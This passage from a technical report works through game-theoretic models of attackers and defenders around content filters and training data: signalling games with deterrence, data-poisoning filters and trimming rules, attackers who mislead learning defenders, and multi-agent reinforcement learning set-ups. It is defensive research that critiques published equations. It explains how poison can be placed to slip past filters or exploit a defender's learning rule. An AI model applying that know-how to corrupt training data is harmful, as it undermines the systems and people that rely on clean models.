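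In the botnet game, the attacker chooses only whether to send, so a model adapted from it has to represent any choice between disguises through the detection rate. The prior probability of an attack also has to be the share of *messages* that come from attackers, which can be very different from attackers' share of senders. In Pawlick and Zhu's scenario, an honest user logs in to one device while an attacker tries many. If 200 fraudsters each wrote to 1,000 websites and 800 honest people each wrote to one, fraudsters would make up 20% of the senders but send 99.6% of the messages. The belief formula does not correct for this difference.

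### A worked case

This example uses the same numbers as the one-receiver example. There are 200 potential attacks for every 800 honest messages, and an alarm sounds for 80% of attacks and 10% of honest messages. The receiver's payoff is 1 for accepting an honest message, −2 for accepting an attack and 0 for blocking. An active response earns the receiver 1 if the sender is an attacker and −1 if the sender is honest.

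In an example with invented figures, 60% of receivers are weak, 30% are strong and 10% are active. The attacker's payoff is 1 for each acceptance, −0.1 for each block and −12 for each active response.

For example, an attack reaches an expected 1,000 receivers, of which 600 are weak and 400 have detectors. The weak receivers all accept it, as do the 80 whose detectors raise no alarm, which makes 680 acceptances and 320 alarms. Even if every alarm led to a block, the attacker would earn 680 − 32 = 648, so blocking alone doesn't deter the attack.

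Each time an active receiver responds instead of blocking, the attacker loses a further 11.9. It takes about 54.5 active responses (648/11.9) to reduce the attacker's payoff to zero. The 100 active receivers see 80 alarms, so if they responded to every alarm, the attacker's payoff would be negative and the attacker would withdraw. But then every alarm would be false, and active receivers would stop responding. In equilibrium they respond to 54.5 of the 80 alarms, or 68%, and block the rest.

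The attackers' behaviour follows from the active receivers' payoffs. A response earns 1 or loses 1, so active receivers are willing to mix responding and blocking only if attacks cause half of all alarms. Every 800 honest messages produce 80 alarms, so attacks must also produce 80. That takes 100 attacks, which means half of the potential attackers persist. Strong receivers block every alarm, because blocking has a higher payoff than accepting whenever attacks cause more than a third of alarms.

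This is the active-deterrence equilibrium. Changing one or two parameters leads to each of the others.

| Change to the example | Equilibrium | Attackers who persist | Reaction to an alarm | Attack messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Active deterrence | 50% | Strong block; active respond to 68% and block the rest | 68% |
| 5% of receivers active, 35% strong | Resistant attacker | 100% | Strong block; active respond to all | 68% |
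| Responding to an honest sender loses 3 | Status quo | 100% | Both block | 68% |
| A block loses the attacker 0.5; 10% weak, 80% strong, 10% active | Vulnerable attacker | 25% | Both block 93% and accept the rest | 33% |

The second row shows that deterrence collapses if fewer than about 6.8% of the receivers are active, because they can't produce 54.5 responses even by reacting to every alarm.

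These results differ from the paper's. With the same inputs, Pawlick and Zhu's printed equation 11 gives an active response to 59% of alarms instead of 68%, and their equation 12 has 56% of attackers persisting instead of 50%. Neither equation appears to follow from their formulas for payoffs and beliefs. Equation 11 seems to assume that detectors never miss an attack, which leaves out the 80 acceptances by strong and active receivers. At a 59% response rate, attackers would still profit, so all of them would persist. Equation 12 counts attackers who withdraw as honest senders. Equation 14, for the vulnerable attacker, does the same and gives 29%, where the correct figure is 25%.

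The paper's formula for the Poisson probabilities also lacks the minus sign in the exponent. *Phishing for Phools in the Internet of Things* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017), a companion paper on the same game, includes it. A modeller should therefore derive the mixing probabilities from the indifference conditions, as with the formulas for leaky deception. The corrections don't change the four regions or the direction of the policy results.

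### Mandatory security and rewards for active defence

Pawlick and Zhu use the model to compare two policies. One is a law that requires basic security, which turns weak receivers into strong ones. The other rewards active receivers for responding to attackers. They find that the law lowers the attack rate by at most a fixed factor, however many devices it covers, while the reward can in principle make the rate arbitrarily low.

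The version of the example in which the attacker loses 0.5 when blocked shows why the law has a limited effect. Blocking alone starts to deter attackers once more than five-sixths of receivers have detectors. Active responses hold the share of attackers who persist at 50% until then, and the share is 25% after that. If active responses weren't worthwhile, so that the law started from the status quo as in Pawlick and Zhu's comparison, the share would fall from 100% to 25%. Extra detectors beyond five-sixths don't lower the attack rate because, as before, receivers mix blocking and accepting only if a third of alarms are for attacks, which fixes the rate at 25%. As more receivers get detectors, each one blocks a smaller share of the messages that raise alarms, from nearly 100% down to the 83% of the one-receiver game. A third of attack messages get through in every case.

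This result depends on receivers being free to ignore their alarms. Pawlick notes in the earlier version that a fully enforceable law would work, although it would pressure designers and users not to comply. The finding applies to a policy that requires everyone to own a detector, not one that requires everyone to act on its alarms.

The result is also about the number of attacks, which can be a poor measure of harm. In the main worked case, a block loses the attacker only 0.1. Blocking wouldn't deter attackers even if every receiver had a detector, because the 20% of attacks that detectors miss would earn more than the blocks lose. If a law made all the weak receivers in this case strong, leaving 90% strong and 10% active, half of the attackers would still persist. But receivers would accept 20% of attack messages instead of 68%, so the number of successful attacks would fall by about 70%.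 Active receivers would need to respond to only 13% of alarms. I would count the law as a success, even though the attack rate wouldn't change.

Rewards work differently because they change the active receivers' point of indifference. If a response to an attacker earns 2 instead of 1, active receivers are willing to respond when a third of alarms are for attacks, and the share of attackers who persist falls from 50% to 25%. Above a reward of 2, the assumption about blocking fails because active receivers choose between responding and accepting, as they do throughout the companion paper, where Pawlick and Zhu rule out simple blocking for them. For a reward $R$ of at least 2, the share who persist is $1/(R+2)$, so a reward of 8 lowers it to 10%. The claim that the attack rate has no lower limit therefore holds in this example.

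Raising the reward also means that a larger share of active responses hit honest senders, which the headline result leaves out. The share rises from half at a reward of 1 to five out of six at a reward of 8, because attackers become rare while false alarms continue at the same rate. Since most alarms are now false, strong receivers stop blocking, and the remaining attacks succeed 92% of the time. Successful attacks still fall by almost three-quarters overall. Whether this reduction justifies the false accusations depends on what an active response does to an innocent person. A note to a moderator does little damage, whereas a report that gets an account closed could do a lot. The model can't show honest senders giving up, because it assumes they always persist. An operator who wants to use rewards should improve the false-alarm rate first. Pawlick's device algorithm does this by allowing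 several login attempts before it treats a sender as suspicious.

The reward also fails if active receivers are too few or respond too mildly. With half as many active receivers, all attackers would persist whatever the reward, because the attack would stay profitable even if active receivers responded to every alarm. If 8% of receivers were active instead of 10%, and 32% were strong, a reward could reduce the share of attackers who persist to 25% but no lower, because strong receivers would start accepting alarmed messages once the share fell below that.

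Pawlick and Zhu also conclude that defenders can cap a botnet's total activity. In the worked case, attackers send one message for every eight honest ones. If the number of potential attackers rose from 200 to 300, the share who persist would fall from a half to a third, so the number of attacks would stay at 100. They compare this with the Conficker botnet of 2008–2009, whose operators had to limit its activity to avoid attracting too much attention. An earlier model of botnet growth, based on the spread of infections, had reached a similar conclusion.

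### When the expected number of receivers drops out

The worked case set the expected number of receivers, $n$, to 1,000 to make the arithmetic easier, but 10 or a million would have given the same 68% and 50%. In the formula for the attacker's payoff, $n$ multiplies the whole sum, so it changes how much an attacker gains or loses but never whether the total is positive. The receivers' payoffs don't contain $n$. In the companion paper, Pawlick and Zhu acknowledge that under these conditions the game is mathematically equivalent to one with a single receiver whose type is random.

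If the attacker's payoffs are linear, meaning that each acceptance is worth the same however many others there are, a modeller doesn't need to estimate the number of targets or use the Poisson distribution. Only the mix of receiver types matters. Correlations don't matter to the attacker either, because an expected total depends only on averages. The Poisson part of the model is useful only when the payoffs aren't linear.

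A fixed cost is enough to make the response rate needed for deterrence depend on the number of targets. Suppose preparing the disguise costs the attacker 500, however many targets there are. In the worked case, with 1,000 expected receivers, the attacker's margin before any active response shrinks from 648 to 148, and active receivers need to respond to about 16% of alarms instead of 68%. With 2,000 receivers, they need to respond to 42%. With 500, the attack can't cover its cost, and no active response is necessary. An attacker whose disguise works on many filters is therefore harder to deter than one whose disguise is made for a single site.

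Tong and colleagues found the same effect in their model with a known number of learners. Each learner trains a linear regression, a model that predicts a score from a weighted sum of features. The attacker sees all the models and picks one set of changes to push every learner's predictions towards a target. The attacker's gains add up across learners, but it pays for the changes only once. Finding the exact equilibrium is intractable, so Tong and colleagues replaced each learner's loss with an upper bound. They proved that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every learner chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

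$$\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\frac{\beta(m+1)}{2\kappa^2}\lVert z-y\rVert^2\,(w^\top w)^2 .$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary prediction error on training inputs $X$ with true scores $y$. The other term penalises large weights, which an attacker can exploit. This penalty grows with the probability $\beta$ that an input is an attack, the distance between the attacker's target $z$ and the true scores, and the number of learners $m$. It shrinks as the cost $\kappa$ of changing an input rises. Going from one learner to five triples the penalty, because more learners make bigger changes worthwhile for the attacker.

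Tong and colleagues tested this with five learners on data about wine quality, house prices and 18,658 PDF files scored for signs of malware. Their equilibrium models withstood the attacks much better than standard regression methods. They assume that every learner knows $\beta$ and $\kappa$, and they suggest overestimating the attacker's strength when these parameters are uncertain. Their models predict scores and don't choose between accepting and blocking, so the result supports the role of a fixed cost in attacks on many learners but doesn't test the signalling game.

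### Thresholds

The linearity assumption also fails when an attack needs a minimum number of successes. Pawlick and Zhu recognise this for the power grid, where automatic controls absorb a small shock but a large one can cause blackouts. They sketch a version in which the damage jumps at a threshold, but solve only the linear version.

For example, suppose an attacker publishes poisoned data that an expected 1,000 curators might use, and the attack succeeds only if at least 250 of them accept it. If each curator independently accepts with probability 27%, the number of acceptances is Poisson with mean 270, and it reaches 250 with a probability of about 89%. If the acceptance rate falls to 24%, the mean is 240 and the probability is about 27%. An 11% drop in expected acceptances therefore cuts the attack's chance of success by more than two-thirds.

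The attack's success now also depends on the expected number of curators. At an acceptance rate of 27%, the attack succeeds about 34% of the time with 900 expected curators and more than 99% of the time with 1,100.

The expected number of curators affects the equilibrium too. Suppose the attacker gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 0.1 for each refusal. With 1,000 expected curators, the attack breaks even when they accept about 26% of the time. With 500, it breaks even at about 48%, so curators could be much less strict and still deter it. If the attacker instead gained 1 for each acceptance, the break-even rate would be 9% for any number of curators.

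These steep changes rely on the acceptances being independent and the number of curators being close to its average. Neither is certain in practice.

| Assumption about the curators | Success at 27% acceptance | Success at 24% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson number, independent decisions | 89% | 27% |
| Either 500 or 1,500, equally likely, independent decisions | 50% | 50% |
| Poisson number, but all use the same filter and get the same result | 27% | 24% |

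In the middle row, the attack always fails with 500 curators and always succeeds with 1,500, so a slightly stricter policy makes no difference. In the bottom row, either everyone accepts the source or nobody does. The average number of acceptances is the same as in the top row, but a small improvement no longer produces a large gain.

The bottom row is especially relevant to classifiers because, as Tong and colleagues point out, separate organisations often train on similar data, which would make their filters miss the same attacks. A Poisson model would then overstate the benefit of small improvements near the threshold, and could badly understate the chance that an attack gets through when the average acceptance rate is low. An operator can check for this by running the same attacks against several filters and counting how often the filters fail together. Milchtaich's more general random-player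 games allow the number of players to follow other distributions, but lack the simple splitting rule that makes Poisson games easy to solve.

### When receivers depend on each other

A threshold can also change the receivers' incentives. Pawlick and Zhu assume that a receiver's payoff doesn't depend on what other receivers do. This assumption fits a device that the attacker either hijacks or doesn't, but it fits a curator less well if the harm comes from the attack as a whole, for example because everyone later uses models trained on the poisoned data.

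If such a curator suffers only when at least 250 accept, refusing makes a difference only when exactly 249 others accept. By environmental equivalence, the number of others who accept follows the same Poisson distribution that an outsider would use for the total number who accept, and the probability of exactly 249 is never more than about 2.5%. Careful checking may then not be worth the effort for any single curator, even though it would be for all of them together. In *Large Poisson Games*, Myerson derives formulas for the probability that one player changes the outcome in this way when the expected number of players is large.

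Active defence can have the opposite problem, because it may work only if enough others join in. A web host might ignore one complaint about a sender but act on two. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) analyses games of this form. In its example, people decide whether to join an online platform. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided. Staying out has a payoff of 0.6, while joining has a payoff of 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise.

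The undecided all stay out when the expected number of people is below about 1.07, and all join when it is above about 6.41. Between these values, both outcomes are equilibria, along with a mixed one, so the model alone doesn't predict which will occur. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears if each person has slightly inaccurate private information about the expected number. As the inaccuracy approaches zero, the undecided join when the expected number is above about 2 and stay out when it is below.

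Websites that share reports about fraudsters could face the same choice. If a site benefits from reporting only when others report too, a reward for active defence might have little effect until sites expect enough others to take part, and a large effect after that. A few sites that always report would help, because in the example the people who always join make joining worthwhile for the undecided. Pawlick and Zhu's model can't show this effect, since each active receiver earns its reward independently of the others.

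## Modelling repeated rounds of attack and filtering

A website that retrains its filter every month screens a new batch of training data each time, and the same attacker may have contributed to every batch. The easiest approach is to model one round of poisoning and screening first, then work out what changes when both sides expect more rounds.

### One round

Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a defender who discards training points that lie too far from the centre of their class. The defender picks a radius $\theta$ and removes everything outside it. The attacker chooses at the same time where to put a fixed number of poisoned points. A point further out does more damage, provided it survives the filter. If $E(r)$ is the damage from a surviving point at radius $r$, and $\Gamma(\theta)$ is the harm from discarding genuine points, the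 attacker's payoff is

$$U=\sum_{r_i\le\theta}E(r_i)+\Gamma(\theta),$$

and the defender's is $-U$.

If the attacker knows the filter's radius, it puts every poisoned point just inside it. The defender's best response is to shrink the radius slightly, which removes all the poison and little genuine data. The attacker then moves its points inwards too, and this continues until shrinking the radius further would do more harm by removing genuine data than good by removing poison. The filter is no longer useful at that point, so the defender opens it completely, and the attacker moves its points back out.

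Ou and Samavi say they prove that the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, but their proposition states only that one is "very unlikely". One can exist if the radius at which poison stops doing damage is also the radius at which the defender stops gaining from a tighter filter. Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, points out that a filter at that radius would be very good, because it leaves the attacker no reason to attack, and reports one apparent case. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) also finds that players use mixed strategies only under certain conditions. Defending must cost less than the harm it prevents, and the cost of attacking must lie between what an attack earns with the defence and what it earns without it.

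In a mixed equilibrium, the attacker's expected damage must be the same at every radius the defender uses. A point at radius $r$ survives if the filter is at least that wide, so $\Pr(\theta\ge r)\,E(r)$ must be equal at all these radii. With two filters, if a point just inside the wide one does twice the damage of a point just inside the narrow one, the defender uses the wide filter half the time. Ou and Samavi's algorithm fixes the number of radii, sets their probabilities by this rule and adjusts the radii to minimise the defender's loss.

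They tested it on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. The best fixed filter was 84.8% accurate, by Ou's later figures. Choosing at random between two filters gave 85.6%, and among three, 86.1%. The 1.3-point gain from using three filters amounts to about 18 of the 1,381 test emails. The published probabilities are also inconsistent, so at least one of the mixtures can't be an exact equilibrium. By the rule above, the two-filter mixture implies that poison inside the widest filter does about twice as much damage as poison inside the narrowest, while the three-filter mixture implies that it does three times as much, for nearly the same pair of filters.

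In Ou's other comparisons, mixing gained between 0.1 and 0.8 points, but the kind of filter mattered more. On Spambase, after a deduction for lost genuine data, a filter shaped to the spread of the data scored 86.3%, compared with 82.6% for the simple radius filter.

Ou also spread the attack over ten days of retraining. Three of the four filters took their settings from clean data on the first day, so ten small injections had the same effect as one large one. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), by contrast, the model links the rounds because it learns a series of tasks, some of which an adversary poisons. With a check between successive tasks, the model still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks.

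### Interactive trimming

The players' memory can also link the rounds. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models a collector who gathers a batch of data each round and discards values above a chosen percentile. The adversary knows the previous threshold and decides how extreme to make its poisoned values. Extreme values do more harm but are easier to trim, and strict trimming discards a lot of honest data.

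The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the order that Fu and colleagues assume. Mild poison does harm of 1, and extreme poison does harm of 6. Lenient trimming removes honest data worth 0.5 to the collector, and strict trimming removes honest data worth 4.

| Collector's payoff, adversary's payoff | Mild poison | Extreme poison |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient trimming | −1.5, 1 | −6.5, 6 |
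| Strict trimming | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |

In a single round, the adversary never does worse with extreme poison, so the collector trims strictly and they get −4 and 0, though both would prefer the top-left cell. In the published table, the signs in the top-right cell appear to be reversed, so that the collector gains from extreme poison and the adversary loses. With those signs, mild play would already be an equilibrium of the single round, and there would be nothing to improve by repeating the game. The paper's definitions support the version above.

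Fu and colleagues propose two rules for sustaining mild play. Under the first, which they call tit-for-tat, the collector trims leniently until data quality falls below an agreed level, then trims strictly in every later round. Game theorists usually call this a grim trigger, because ordinary tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move and so returns to cooperation once the opponent does. Under the second, the elastic rule, the collector adjusts the next trimming threshold in proportion to how far the last poison was from an agreed position.

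Both sides can benefit from restraint only because the game isn't zero-sum. Discarding honest data hurts the collector without helping the adversary, so both can benefit from avoiding it. Ou and Samavi assume the opposite, that every genuine point removed helps the attacker. On that assumption, the adversary would get 4 from strict trimming and 1.5 from mutual restraint, so it would prefer the punishment. Interactive trimming therefore suits defence against a fraudster who wants particular examples in the training set, but not against a saboteur who gains when honest data is discarded.

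The theory behind the rules is weak. Fu and colleagues adopt as an axiom the principle of least action, under which a physical system takes the path that minimises a single quantity. They treat accumulated payoffs as positions and rounds as time. But players in a game each maximise their own payoff, and nothing makes them jointly minimise any quantity. The derivation also implies that payoffs under the elastic rule oscillate forever, whereas with the update formulas used in the experiments, at the stronger of the two settings, any departure from the resting point halves each round. The rules don't depend on the derivation, though, so the tests can still be used to judge them.

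The tests used five datasets. On three standard ones, with 600 to 20,000 records, Fu and colleagues clustered the data after 20 rounds. Accepting everything worked best when poison made up at most 1% of the data, but the new rules clearly beat fixed thresholds when it made up 20–50%. In a classification test on the smallest dataset, accuracy was 96.8% without poison, 95.5% with poison and no defence, about 95% with fixed thresholds and 95.6–96.1% with the new rules. On more than a million taxi pick-up times, with random noise added for privacy, trimming beat an existing method at every noise level. The full fifth dataset, of 284,807 card transactions, contained two isolated points, which Fu and colleagues interpret as fraudulent and premium customers. The danger of trimming is that it can remove such points, and each of the new rules lost one of them.

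The simulated adversary followed a script, so these results don't show that an adversary would choose restraint. It put its poison one percentile point below the cut-off against one of the fixed thresholds, but at least three points below the nominal cut-off against the elastic rule from the second round on. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a milder attack. The elastic formula, as printed, also moves the threshold in the wrong direction. With a nominal threshold at the 90th percentile and the stronger setting, poison at the 99th percentile moves the next threshold to the 94th, while poison at the 87th moves it to the 88th. An adversary free to choose could use extreme poison in one round to get more lenient trimming in the next.

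### When restraint pays

With the payoffs in the table, restraint gives the adversary 1 each round. An extreme attack gives 6 once, then 0 in every later round because strict trimming becomes permanent. If the adversary values a payoff in the next round at $d$ times the same payoff now, where $d$ is the discount factor, restraint is worth $1+d+d^2+\dots=1/(1-d)$. Restraint is at least as good as an extreme attack if this sum is at least 6, which requires $d$ to be at least 5/6.

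The collector has to punish an attack for several rounds to deter it. Ordinary tit-for-tat would trim strictly for only one round, so the adversary would gain 5 immediately and lose at most 1 later. Even with $d$ = 0.9, the collector needs eight rounds of strict trimming to make the attack unprofitable.

The arrangement collapses if the last round is known. An attack in that round can't be punished later, so the adversary attacks and the collector trims strictly. Because this happens whatever came before, an attack in the previous round can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fu and colleagues recognise this and assume that collection never ends. An uncertain end is less harmful, but it lowers $d$. If the adversary's discount factor is 0.95 and the operator has a 15% chance each month of replacing the whole system, the effective factor is about 0.81,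 which is too low to sustain the arrangement.

Imperfect detection raises the bar further. Suppose the collector misses an extreme attack with probability $p$, and mistakes a mild round for an extreme one with probability $f$. The adversary can now keep attacking until the collector notices, while restraint may end in punishment anyway. Restraint pays if

$$d\ge\frac{5}{6(1-f)-p}.$$

| Attacks missed | False alarms per round | Discount factor needed |
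|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.96 |
| 0% | 20% | Impossible |

Fu and colleagues derive a condition of this form that does not include false alarms. False alarms weaken the incentive for restraint the most here. Once they occur in more than one round in six, restraint is not worthwhile at any level of patience. However, Fu and colleagues note that an accidental trigger is eventually certain under a permanent punishment, and they offer the elastic rule as a remedy.

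Disposable identities matter if the operator punishes accounts instead of trimming everyone's data more strictly. An adversary who can replace a banned account at once earns 6 minus the price of a new account every round, so holding back is worthwhile only if an account costs at least 5. The operator could ignore each new account's submissions for a while, but with $d$ = 0.9 this would again take eight rounds, and honest newcomers would also have to wait. Trimming the whole batch avoids the problem of identities, but if several adversaries contribute to the batch, a single impatient one triggers the punishment for all of them, and the others then have no reason to hold back.

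I would not rely on restraint for the website, given how many of these conditions it fails. Some recent models do not need it. In *Game of Coding* (2026), a collector sets a threshold for accepting reports, and an adversary wants to cause errors but gains only if the collector accepts. Many adversarial nodes are equivalent to one, so extra identities don't help. *VISTA* (2026) applies this to repeated rounds of training a shared model and finds that a fixed threshold is generally not the best policy. In *Learning from Acceptance* (2026), the collector doesn't know what the adversary wants and has to learn a good threshold from experience. The last two models assume a myopic adversary, who maximises only the current round's payoff. This removes the need for threats, but it also rules out an adversary who accepts a loss now to influence later thresholds.

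### Choosing among classifiers over repeated play

A defender can also respond to what it learns by switching classifiers. Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, give the defender three classifiers for judging whether Yelp reviews are positive or negative. One was trained normally, and the other two were also trained on reviews in which an attacker had changed one or two characters. The attacker's hidden type is the number of characters it changes, from zero to three. The defender plays simulated rounds against a model of the attacker, searches ahead through possible sequences of moves, and updates its belief about how common each type is.

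| Characters changed | Ordinary classifier | Most hardened classifier | Choice by repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

The most hardened classifier was more accurate than the repeated-play method in every row. Dasgupta and colleagues consider the method successful because it kept accuracy close to this level while often using less hardened classifiers, which need fewer resources and so raised the defender's overall payoff. But the three classifiers share one network design and should take about the same computation to run. If most of the extra resources go into hardening, the defender has already spent them and should use the hardened classifier. The method makes more sense where robust classifiers are slower or make more errors on ordinary inputs.

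The defender's belief came within 5% of the true mix of attacks after about six trials. However, the simulated attacker drew its types from a fixed distribution, so the mix the defender was estimating never changed. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary could behave in a way that misleads the learner.

### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an attacker can gain by misleading a defender that learns from its choices. In one example, a defender with one guard protects two targets. A successful attack earns the attacker 3 at target A or 1 at target B, and the defender loses 1 in either case. If the defender knows these payoffs, it guards A three-quarters of the time, so the attacker earns 3/4 on average and the defender gets −1/4. If the defender must instead learn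 the attacker's payoffs from its choices, the attacker can behave as if A were worth only 1. The defender then guards each target half the time, which lets the attacker earn an average of 3/2 by attacking A and lowers the defender's payoff to −1/2.

The attacker has made the defender believe that the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to play the defender's maximin strategy, which is best against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing anything, so it gained nothing by learning. The theorem leaves out the attacker's losses while the defender is learning, and it assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretence afterwards.

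In the website example, that loss can be small. In the earlier payoff table for strict and lenient filters, an attacker who loses €5 per blocked fraud stays away from the strict filter, so the operator should keep it. Suppose the operator doesn't know this figure and tries the strict filter for a few months to find out. The attacker can bluff by sending disguised frauds anyway, as an attacker who loses only €3 per blocked fraud would. The bluff loses the attacker €5 a month in total, but if the operator concludes that the figure is €3, it switches to the lenient filter and the attacker then earns €22 a month. The attacker would recover the €20 lost in a four-month trial in the first month under the lenient filter. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the trial would have to last more than 16 months to make the bluff unprofitable.

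The defender does better to decide in advance how to use what it learns. In the guard example, it can commit to guarding B slightly less than the learned optimum. An attacker who pretends that both targets are worth 1 must then attack B to keep up the pretence, and gets about 1/2, less than the 3/4 from behaving honestly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) works out a similar case with two types of poacher. When one type imitates the other, the defender's average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0, and a small change to the defender's policy restores it to 0.2475. In larger games, even finding a good approximation to the best policy is intractable in general. More simply, the website's operator can rely on the market price of accounts, which the attacker can't easily fake.

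*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) shows that a leader can gain from learning over repeated play even when the follower is free to deceive, contrary to the view that nobody can learn from a fully strategic opponent. This is compatible with the theorem about maximin strategies, which concerns a defender who takes the observed behaviour at face value. Deception can even help the defender. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives an example in which manipulation partly corrects a bias in the leader's estimates.

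Simple learning rules are easy to exploit. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026), an adversary orders the attacker types so that a defender who relies on past frequencies keeps choosing badly, and the defender's losses relative to a better strategy grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies learners that use upper confidence bounds, a rule that favours options that have done well or that the learner has rarely tried. Dasgupta and colleagues use a version of this rule in their search. An opponent can make one option give high rewards at first and then change its own play so that the option is no longer the learner's best choice, though this doesn't benefit the opponent in every game.

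Often only some attackers are deceptive. *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, 2024) models a defender that fits one number, $\lambda$, to the behaviour of a whole population of attackers. At $\lambda$ = 0 the attackers choose targets at random, and as $\lambda$ rises they choose the most profitable ones more reliably. One fully rational attacker distorts the defender's estimate of $\lambda$ by adding misleading attacks to the data. If the defender knows what share of attacks the deceiver controls, it can work out the range of true values of $\lambda$ that could have produced the distorted estimate. It then chooses the strategy with the best worst-case result over that range, while also allowing for the deceiver's own attack.

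In simulated games with 50 honest attacks on each of five defender strategies, this method gave the defender a much higher payoff than trusting the estimate. The advantage grew with the deceiver's share of the attacks. The method requires the defender to know both that share and the attackers' payoffs, but the website's operator knows neither exactly.

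## Training attacker and defender with multi-agent reinforcement learning

The defences in the repeated games so far followed short rules, such as trimming strictly after an extreme attack. The best policy for a filter in daily use may depend on months of submissions, refusals and retraining, making it too complex to work out by hand. Multi-agent reinforcement learning searches for such policies by having a simulated attacker and defender play each other many times, each adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward.

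### The running filter as a Markov game

Before training, the modeller has to write the contest as a Markov game, in which the players' actions change a shared state. The game for the website could have the following parts.

| Part of the game | On the website |
|---|---|
| State | The filter, its training set (including any poison), each account's record, what the attacker has learned, and the days left until retraining |
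| Operator's observations | Submissions and their scores, moderators' labels, complaints |
| Attacker's observations | The attacker's own submissions and whether each one appeared |
| Attacker's actions | Send a bold fraud, a disguised fraud or a harmless submission; open a new account; wait |
| Operator's actions | Publish, block or ban; once a month, choose which examples to train on |
| Transitions | Submissions enter the training set with their labels, bans close accounts, and retraining replaces the filter |
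| Rewards | The payoffs from the earlier table, such as −€10 for the operator and +€10 for the attacker when a bold fraud appears |

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (Landolt, Würsch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes Markov games in which players see the whole state from partially observable ones, in which each player sees only part of it. The website's game is partially observable because the attacker never sees the training set and the operator never sees who is behind an account.

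The state has to include everything that affects what happens next, including the training set, without which the simulated attacker could never discover slow poisoning. Honest senders don't need a policy of their own; *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) treats honest queries as moves by chance. The paper first appeared as *Adversarial Markov Games*, and its latest version dates from May 2025.

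The two sides also act at different speeds. In the game that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study, the defence responds to every query, while one of the attacks changes its settings only after a batch of queries. On the website, the attacker might move daily and the operator monthly. Zrnic and colleagues showed that relative speed decides which side leads, so giving each side one move per step in a simulation builds in an assumption about leadership.

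Each player $i$ then looks for a policy $\pi_i$, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations. The best policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\gamma^k\,r_{i,k}\Big],$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the player's reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

### Why learning replaces hand solution

Backward induction solved the earlier example of two filters because the attacker had only five decisions to make and stopped after a success. Suppose instead that an attacker sends ten submissions, each bold, disguised or harmless, and learns each time whether it appeared. Each submission has six possible outcomes, so there are about 60 million possible histories after ten. A complete strategy must specify an action for every one of them.

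A neural network can replace that list. It maps the recent history to a probability for each action, so that similar histories lead to similar actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network after each batch of play, making actions more likely if they brought more reward than expected. The learner needs only a simulator that returns the next observation and reward, not a formula for the transition probabilities, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues consider intractable to specify in most security problems. The modeller still has to build that simulator, and an error in the price of accounts or the behaviour of honest senders will carry over into the learned policy.

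If the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ is fixed, the defender faces an ordinary one-player problem, with the attacker as part of the environment. When both can see the state $s$, the probability that the defender's action $a_D$ leads to state $s'$ is

$$P_D(s'\mid s,a_D)=\sum_{a_A}\pi_A(a_A\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_A,a_D).$$

A defender that solves this problem has found a best response to $\pi_A$. But if the attacker is also learning, $\pi_A$ changes, which changes the probabilities on the left. The defender's earlier experience then comes from an environment that no longer exists. The attacker has the same problem because the defender's policy is changing too, so the convergence guarantees for a single learner don't apply.

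### A game with two attacks and two filters

A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. The table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10% | 60% |
| Attack 2 | 70% | 20% |

If the two sides take turns switching to their best response, they cycle forever, as in the links-and-text example. The attack's success rate is 70% after the attacker switches to attack 2, 20% after the operator switches to filter 2, 60% after the attacker returns to attack 1, and 10% after the operator returns to filter 1.

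If both sides switch at the same pace, attacks succeed 40% of the time on average over the cycle. If the attacker responds within a day and the operator takes a month, the success rate is nearly always 70% or 60% and averages about 65%. If the operator is faster, the average is about 15%.

A mixed strategy avoids the cycle. If the operator uses filter 1 with probability $q$, attack 1 succeeds with probability $0.1q+0.6(1-q)=0.6-0.5q$ and attack 2 with probability $0.7q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.5q$. These are equal at $q=0.4$, where each attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the operator always used the same filter, an attacker who knew which one would succeed at least 60% of the time. In equilibrium, the attacker uses each attack half the time.

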